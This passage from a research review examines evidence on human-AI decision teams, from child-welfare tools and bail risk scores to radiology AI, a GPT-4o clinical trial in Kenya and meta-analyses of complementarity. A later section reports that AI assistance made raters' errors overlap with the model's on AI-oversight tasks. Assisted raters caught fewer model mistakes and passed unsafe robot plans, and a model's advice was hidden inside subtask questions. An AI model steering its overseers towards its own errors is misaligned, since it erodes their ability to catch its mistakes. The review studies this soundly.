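In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions from the same hotline and interviewed the workers. They found that workers with the tool had a smaller gap between Black and white children than the tool would have had alone. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*", repeated the calculations. These are the corrected shares of children screened in:

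| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers using the tool had a gap less than half as large as the tool's own, and almost the same as the gap in their decisions before they had the tool. On these figures, the tool neither noticeably widened nor narrowed the workers' gap.

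The tool's gap also depends on the threshold for investigation. The figure above assumes an investigation of every child the tool rates as high-risk, 58% of all children, while workers investigated about 47% of Black and white children combined. If only the children it marks as mandatory were investigated, about 26% of all children, the gap would be 11.7 points. At the workers' investigation rate, the tool's gap would probably fall between its gaps at these two thresholds, so it would still be larger than the workers' gap.

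The workers' gap didn't grow, which is surprising because moving every decision 30% of the way towards the tool's would have widened it from 7.8 points to 10.8. Either the workers followed the tool more in some cases than in others, or the reports changed between the two periods. De-Arteaga and colleagues' records suggest that workers used the tool selectively. Among cases that deserved the "mandatory" mark, screening rose for both groups after the tool arrived, but slightly more for white children.

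Two other studies go further and find that a tool reduced the gap. Rittenhouse and co-authors, in a paper accepted in May 2026, also studied the introduction of the Allegheny tool and found that it narrowed the differences between Black and white children in both screening and removals from home. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with a child-protection tool in which access to risk scores reduced racial disparities among children with low scores. The paper suggests that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

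This is the best field evidence of cancellation, and it shows how a tool with a large racial gap might still reduce the gap in workers' decisions. Suppose workers alone would investigate 30 of 100 low-scoring Black children and 20 of 100 low-scoring white children. If they investigate 18 of each because of the scores, the gap among low-scoring children disappears, even if the tool gives more Black children high scores. But workers have to override enough of those high scores to keep the gap from growing among high-scoring children.

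The gap in screening rates is also only a rough measure of bias, since the two groups of children may face different risks. Rittenhouse and co-authors therefore also looked at wrongly investigated and wrongly dismissed reports, and their analysis suggests that the gap narrowed without reducing either group's welfare.

### Judges with risk scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 working paper by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the scores more often. Judges also overrode the favourable recommendations that came with low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. If this account is right, the judges' selective use of the scores compounded bias.

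De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe research on sentencing recommendations that people in Maryland had miscalculated. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low and discount those that were too high. This would have shortened sentences on average even if both kinds of error had been equally common. No AI was involved, but because the errors arose in ordinary work rather than an experiment, the research is useful evidence that professionals can accept errors in one direction more readily than in the other.

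Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the adoption of risk scores in sentencing. An earlier version of the paper reports that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. Yet neither public safety nor incarceration rates detectably improved. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

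One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Whether this is a bias depends on the purpose of a sentence. A judge who wants only to prevent crime makes a mistake by ignoring the risk. But many people think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a judge who agrees may knowingly accept the extra risk. Stevenson and Doleac describe the judges' deviations as "suggestive of alternative objectives". Their study therefore shows neither compounding nor cancellation if bias means deviation from a correct answer.

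AI tools rarely seem to have large effects in either direction in the courts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### What the records leave out

Records from real work have an obvious advantage over experiments, because the decisions mattered. They also lack information that an experimenter would collect.

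Outcomes are visible only for some decisions. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. If a hotline worker dismisses a report, later abuse may stay hidden. An investigation can also affect the outcome that the tool predicts, because a child is less likely to be removed from home if nobody investigates. In Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues' original data, the Allegheny tool alone looked more accurate than workers who used it (51.0% against 46.5%). In the corrected data it looked less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

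Workers also have information that never enters the records. One hotline worker may investigate a family with a low risk score because a child was screaming in the background of the call, while another may do so out of prejudice. These decisions look identical in the data, so an analyst will overestimate workers' bias by counting every override as a mistake, or underestimate it by assuming that workers always had a good reason.

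The third difficulty is that people choose when to use a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists who engaged moderately with the AI agreed with it more than those who engaged a little or a lot. Moderate engagement may not cause this agreement, because radiologists may look harder at the AI's findings on difficult scans, which people and AI also judge differently.

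The same study shows that growing over-reliance is hard to recognise. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the rate of agreement can't show which. Follow-up scans are of limited help. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of later scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment may also have dissolved real clots before the later scan.

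Random assignment solves part of the problem, even when some outcomes remain hidden. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compare a judge's decisions with and without a risk score. The table below uses invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 arrestees, randomly assigned so that the judge sees risk scores for only one group. Cash bail is money that a defendant must pay to be released before trial.

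| Decision and outcome | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, came to court | 580 | 600 |
| Released without bail, didn't come | 120 | 100 |
| Cash bail imposed | 300 | 300 |

Nobody knows how many of the 300 people in each bottom row would have come to court without bail. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should contain about the same number who would have come. With the scores, the judge released 20 more of these people, and so must have imposed bail needlessly on 20 fewer. The judge also released 20 fewer people who failed to come, so the scores prevented 40 errors in total. This reasoning holds only if the scores affect defendants solely through the judge's decision. Comparing the judge with the tool alone is harder, because the tool would release some people whom the judge never released.

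In their randomised trial, Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that risk recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary results from a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, which had little overall effect on a judge's decisions. But the score seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. It therefore appeared to widen an existing gap between men and women, with no substantial effect on racial differences. Its authors call this evidence suggestive. If it holds up in the full data, it would be a case of biases compounding on gender but neither compounding nor cancelling on race.

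### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Most of the deployed tools in these studies are older scoring systems that give a number, a mark or a flag. They don't write arguments or adapt to what the user says. Field evidence on language models is much thinner, but *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The staff were clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care.

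Of 103 clinical officers, 52 had help from GPT-4o. The model read these officers' notes as they typed and returned a green signal for no problems, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones, along with advice they could accept or ignore. A panel of family physicians judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers, not patients, so the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the assisted patients but 9% of the unassisted ones. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large harm to the average patient and is consistent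 with a modest benefit.

The officers' notes did improve. The odds that the panel rated the recorded diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher with the model. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so better notes don't prove that the officers reasoned better.

Agweyu and colleagues didn't set out to measure bias, but they did examine a mistake many clinicians make out of habit, giving antibiotics for fevers that don't need them. They found no evidence that the model changed how often officers used antibiotics correctly, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real change in either direction. The trial therefore shows neither compounding nor cancellation for this habit. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit may be too ingrained for the model to shift, or that the analysis included too few feverish patients to tell.

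Officers often set aside some or all of the model's advice when it issued a red alert. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the model's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. At most 195 of those could have been decisions to follow the advice fully, so at least 521 involved setting aside some or all of it. Under-use was the larger problem here, as it was for the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues, but not in the trials with planted errors.

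Compounding is more likely when the signal is green than when it is red. Red alerts appear when the model disagrees with the officer, so they can show whether the officer accepts a correction. With a green signal, the officer and the model may have made the same mistake, and the officer stops looking. To find those cases, a panel would have to review consultations that ended in green and compare the officers' errors with those of colleagues who saw similar patients without the model.

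## How much human-AI teams gain in practice

Some tools helped the professionals who used them, some misled them and some changed little. To estimate the average effect, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each paper had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. In over 95% of the setups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

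To compare tasks with different scoring, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

| Joint performance compared with | Results included | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person and AI | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
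| The better of the two | Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two | Person stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two | AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but worse than the stronger of the two would have done alone. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing text, people and AI together may do better than either alone, but the average gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

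The gain over people alone is probably smaller than 0.64. Vaccaro and colleagues found that less precise studies reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, and they didn't correct for this. They didn't find the same pattern in the comparison with the stronger party.

The averages are also a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform. Sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation in the comparison with the stronger party, so most of the differences between results are real. And the scores mostly measure accuracy rather than bias.

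### Why it matters who is stronger

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and co-authors that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

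A rough calculation supports this explanation. It assumes that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's and that people always chose one of the two answers. Resolving every disagreement correctly would then have put accuracy about 15 points above the stronger party's for the reviews and 14 points above it for the birds, so the room for improvement was about equal. But people would have resolved only 60% of the disagreements about reviews correctly, compared with 69% if they had always sided with the AI. For birds, they would have resolved 86% correctly, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer.

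Results from 2020 to 2023 may apply only partly to current systems. The average of −0.23 depends on how often the AI was stronger than the person. Combining the last two rows of the table gives −0.23 if the person was stronger in about three results out of ten. If that share fell to one in ten and nothing else changed, the average would be about −0.44. The finding that explanations made no significant difference may also be out of date, because few systems of that period could produce arguments as fluent as a current chat model's. The difficulty of telling good advice from bad depends less on how new the model is, and two studies from 2026, described below, found it again.

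### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and argue that the average is too pessimistic. The typical study had one session with 30 cases and no practice, and did not tell participants the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions that did.

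Without feedback, human-AI teams performed 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. With feedback, they performed 0.12 better, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31 (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48), and explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30 (95% credible interval from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48). People may need to see the right answers to learn which explanations to believe.

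The evidence is thin, since only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and feedback wasn't randomly assigned in any of the papers. Feedback also isn't always enough. Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiments saw 25 correct answers and still misjudged which advisers were more accurate. In many jobs, people get feedback late or never.

### More accurate on average, but wrong about the same things

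Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested newer models on tasks that resemble overseeing AI systems. Raters judged, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. In total, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Each item got three unaided judgements and three with each of two kinds of assistance. The most common answer among three raters counted as the committee's answer.

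Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so a team that chose the correct answer whenever either had it would score 78.0%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the other model, that maximum was 76.6%. Some of this room for improvement comes from the choice of tasks. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several others because models already did them almost perfectly.

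In the first kind of assistance, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence. In the second, which Shi and colleagues call iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. The last two columns below are derived from the shares that Shi and colleagues report.

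| Committee and model | Committee accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Error correlation (φ) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 0.39 | 78.0% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 0.62 | 72.4% |
| Unaided, with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 0.41 | 76.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 0.68 | 71.4% |

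With assistance, committees did better where the model was right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, but much worse where it was wrong. Gemini's subtasks raised average accuracy by 2 points because Gemini was right more often than wrong. But the committees' errors began to overlap with Gemini's, and the ceiling fell by about 5 points. Assisted people's errors were about as similar to the model's as Sonnet's errors were to Gemini's (φ = 0.60).

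An organisation that checked only its reviewers' accuracy would therefore prefer those who used Gemini's subtasks. But they caught 22% of Gemini's mistakes, compared with 36% for the other group, so they would be the worse choice if their job is to catch those mistakes.

Assistance also made raters more willing to accept robot plans, which offset their excess caution but let more unsafe plans through. When unaided committees and Sonnet disagreed about a detailed plan, Sonnet had usually accepted it and the committee had refused it, whether or not the plan was safe. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance, but accuracy on unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

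Seeing alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer to a deception question was wrong but another of its candidate answers was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one case, an AI trading agent told its manager that it had considered an insider tip. The correct answer was that this message was not deceptive. All three unaided raters got it right, but all three who saw Sonnet's candidates called the message deceptive. Those three were less confident than the unaided raters, which suggests they doubted the answer they gave.

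### Did the assistance cause the overlap?

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison isn't causal. They collected the unaided and assisted judgements in separate rounds of recruitment, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Just 11 people made all the unaided judgements of robot plans, so a few careful raters could have affected the result.

A difference in skill alone wouldn't easily explain the pattern, however. If the assisted raters had only been less skilled, they should have done worse on all kinds of items, but they did better where the model was right. Something pulled their answers towards the model's, most likely the assistance, though the size of its effect is less certain.

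The comparison also uses answers the models gave separately, not the advice each rater saw. On one set of factual questions, committees who saw Sonnet's candidates scored 26.3 points lower than unaided committees. Sonnet could search the web when Shi and colleagues tested it alone, but not when it assisted raters. Much of the drop may therefore come from giving raters a weaker version of Sonnet than the one in the comparison.

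A study like this can easily produce small gains by accident. At first, the program that read the answers to questions about culture discarded 25.8% of the unaided ratings because of their format, but almost none of the ratings made with Gemini's subtasks. Shi and colleagues found that this difference had created most of the subtasks' apparent benefit on those questions, and they corrected the error.

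### Rules for choosing between the two answers

An alternative is to collect the person's and the model's answers separately and let a rule choose between them. Shi and colleagues tested this in 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below that of the better of the person and the model alone.

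Some rules helped. One rule chose whichever was more consistent, the unaided committee or five repeated answers from Sonnet, and scored 67.9% on the test items, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The ceiling on those items was 79.1%, so the rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

Confidence is a weak guide to who is right. If we pick one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for Gemini is 68%. Agreement within the human committee is higher for the right answer 64% of the time.

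Consistency is a particularly poor guide to accuracy when a model is biased. Asking a model the same question five times reveals its noise, but a biased model may give the same wrong answer every time. On unsafe robot tasks, the rule did not use 39 correct human answers because Sonnet's wrong answers were as unanimous as the committees' correct ones, and the rule favoured the model in a tie.

Assistance can also undermine such a rule. In the insider-trading case, Sonnet's confidence was low enough that a rule based on it would have handed the decision to people. Unaided raters would have corrected Sonnet's mistake, but the assisted raters had already adopted it.

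### Dividing the task

People who can't reliably judge whole answers might still contribute to the parts of a task they are good at. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average gain over whichever of the two did better alone was 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

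In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of subtask delegation on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model broke each question into about nine parts and passed those it was unsure about to people, who answered about a fifth of them. It then combined the answers.

The results depended on whether the question split naturally into parts. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that needed a web search, but fell by 41.7 on graduate-level science questions. There were only 122 questions across eight sets, so each of these changes comes from a few answers.

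Accuracy didn't change on the questions about deception. GPT-5-mini had divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and included nothing about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues later had Gemini state the purpose of the task and explain how each part served it. Committee accuracy on the test items from one set of deception questions was still only 48.0%, compared with 46.9% without help.

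Dividing a task into questions can also hide a model's advice inside them. On questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work. In another case, raters judged which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Gemini generated questions about which reply showed more empathy and which was better overall, and filled in the same reply for both. All three assisted raters chose that reply, while all three unaided raters correctly chose the other.

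### Giving the model the opposite errors

Developers can often trade one kind of error for another, for example by making a tool raise an alarm on weaker evidence. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether such adjustments could offset users' own errors. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game for Alzheimer's research in which volunteers watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled.

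Players judged 40 videos alone, practised with a simulated AI, and then judged another 40 with its advice. Half the videos showed stalls. Alone, players recognised 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalls. The AI had three versions, each right 75% of the time. One missed stalls and raised false alarms equally often, one missed many stalls, and one raised many false alarms.

The published error rates imply how often players answered "stalled", which an unbiased player would do for 50% of the videos.

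| Version of the AI | AI answers "stalled" | Players alone | Players with the AI | Players' accuracy, alone and with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 41% | 43.5% | 66% → 72% |
| Misses stalls | 30% | 40.5% | 38% | 66% → 72% |
| Raises false alarms | 70% | 41% | 45.5% | 68% → 77% |

The AI with the opposite bias halved the players' bias, from 9 points below the correct rate to 4.5. The AI that shared their bias increased it from 9.5 to 12, even though accuracy rose by 6 points. The invented record of 200 dengue patients at the start showed the same combination of higher accuracy and greater bias. Inkpen and colleagues didn't test these shifts for significance, and the estimates are rough because each version had only about 19 players.

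Players also recognised slightly more flowing vessels with the AI that raised false alarms (81%, up from 77%), although copying it would have lowered that share. They were already good at recognising flowing vessels, so they could reject many of the false alarms. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because no group completed all the stages without an AI.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly overall between the three versions. Among players of middling skill, it rose from 70% to 80% with the AI that raised false alarms and by about 4 points with each of the others, but only eight of these players used the false-alarm version. The players' bias may also have been sensible, because flowing vessels are four times as common as stalls in the ordinary game. An AI tuned to offset a bias measured on an even mix of the two could cause too many false alarms in that game.

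Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), whom Xu and colleagues cite, take the idea further by training a model directly for the performance of the human-machine team. Ordinary training penalises an error equally whether or not the person would catch it, while training for the team can give a larger penalty to errors the person would miss.

Such training needs a record of people's decisions, which may become outdated once they see the model's advice. Shi and colleagues make the same criticism of standard methods for deciding when a model should defer to a person. Those methods treat human skill as fixed, but the assisted raters caught far fewer of the model's errors than the unaided ones.

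### When the model is far ahead

As a model improves, there are fewer cases that only the person gets right and more cases where the person would change a correct answer to a wrong one. The table shows this for a person who is right 62.5% of the time, like the unaided committees, assuming the error correlation stays at 0.4.

| Model's accuracy | Person right, model wrong | Person wrong, model right |
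|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 22.3% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 27.9% |

When the model is 65% accurate, a rule for choosing between the human's answer and the model's can help even if it is only slightly better than chance. When the model is 90% accurate, the rule could add less than half a percentage point of accuracy, and it would have to find one useful correction among about 60 harmful ones. If human and model errors were completely unrelated, the possible gain at 90% would be 6 points, but there would still be five harmful corrections for each useful one.

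Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of items and human committees on 49.9%. The committees were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model alone. A study of that size could hardly detect such a small gain, so it may be due to chance.

When an AI's errors are positively correlated with the user's, Byun and Wilder describe relying on it as a move towards automation rather than complementarity, because the user benefits mainly by letting the AI make up for their own weakness.

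People can still gain a great deal from working with an AI that is better at the task than they are. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people did 0.74 standard deviations better with such an AI than alone. If a much better model is also less biased, its advice can cancel much of a person's own bias. More of the bias that remains in the joint decision then comes from the model, and the person will have trouble noticing it.

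The possible gain may shrink more slowly than the table suggests, because the correlation between human and model errors may change as models improve. If a better model first stops making the mistakes that people also make, people will catch the remaining ones more easily. The results on LeGris and colleagues' puzzles suggest the opposite, because the more accurate model's errors looked more like human errors.

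People may also know things the model doesn't. The raters in these studies judged the same written material as the models, so the studies leave out much of what a person could add at work. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, for example, heard the calls, while the tool had only the records. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that rare but serious errors are another reason to keep a person involved. A reviewer who catches one dangerous plan in a thousand barely changes the average accuracy, but may still be worth employing.
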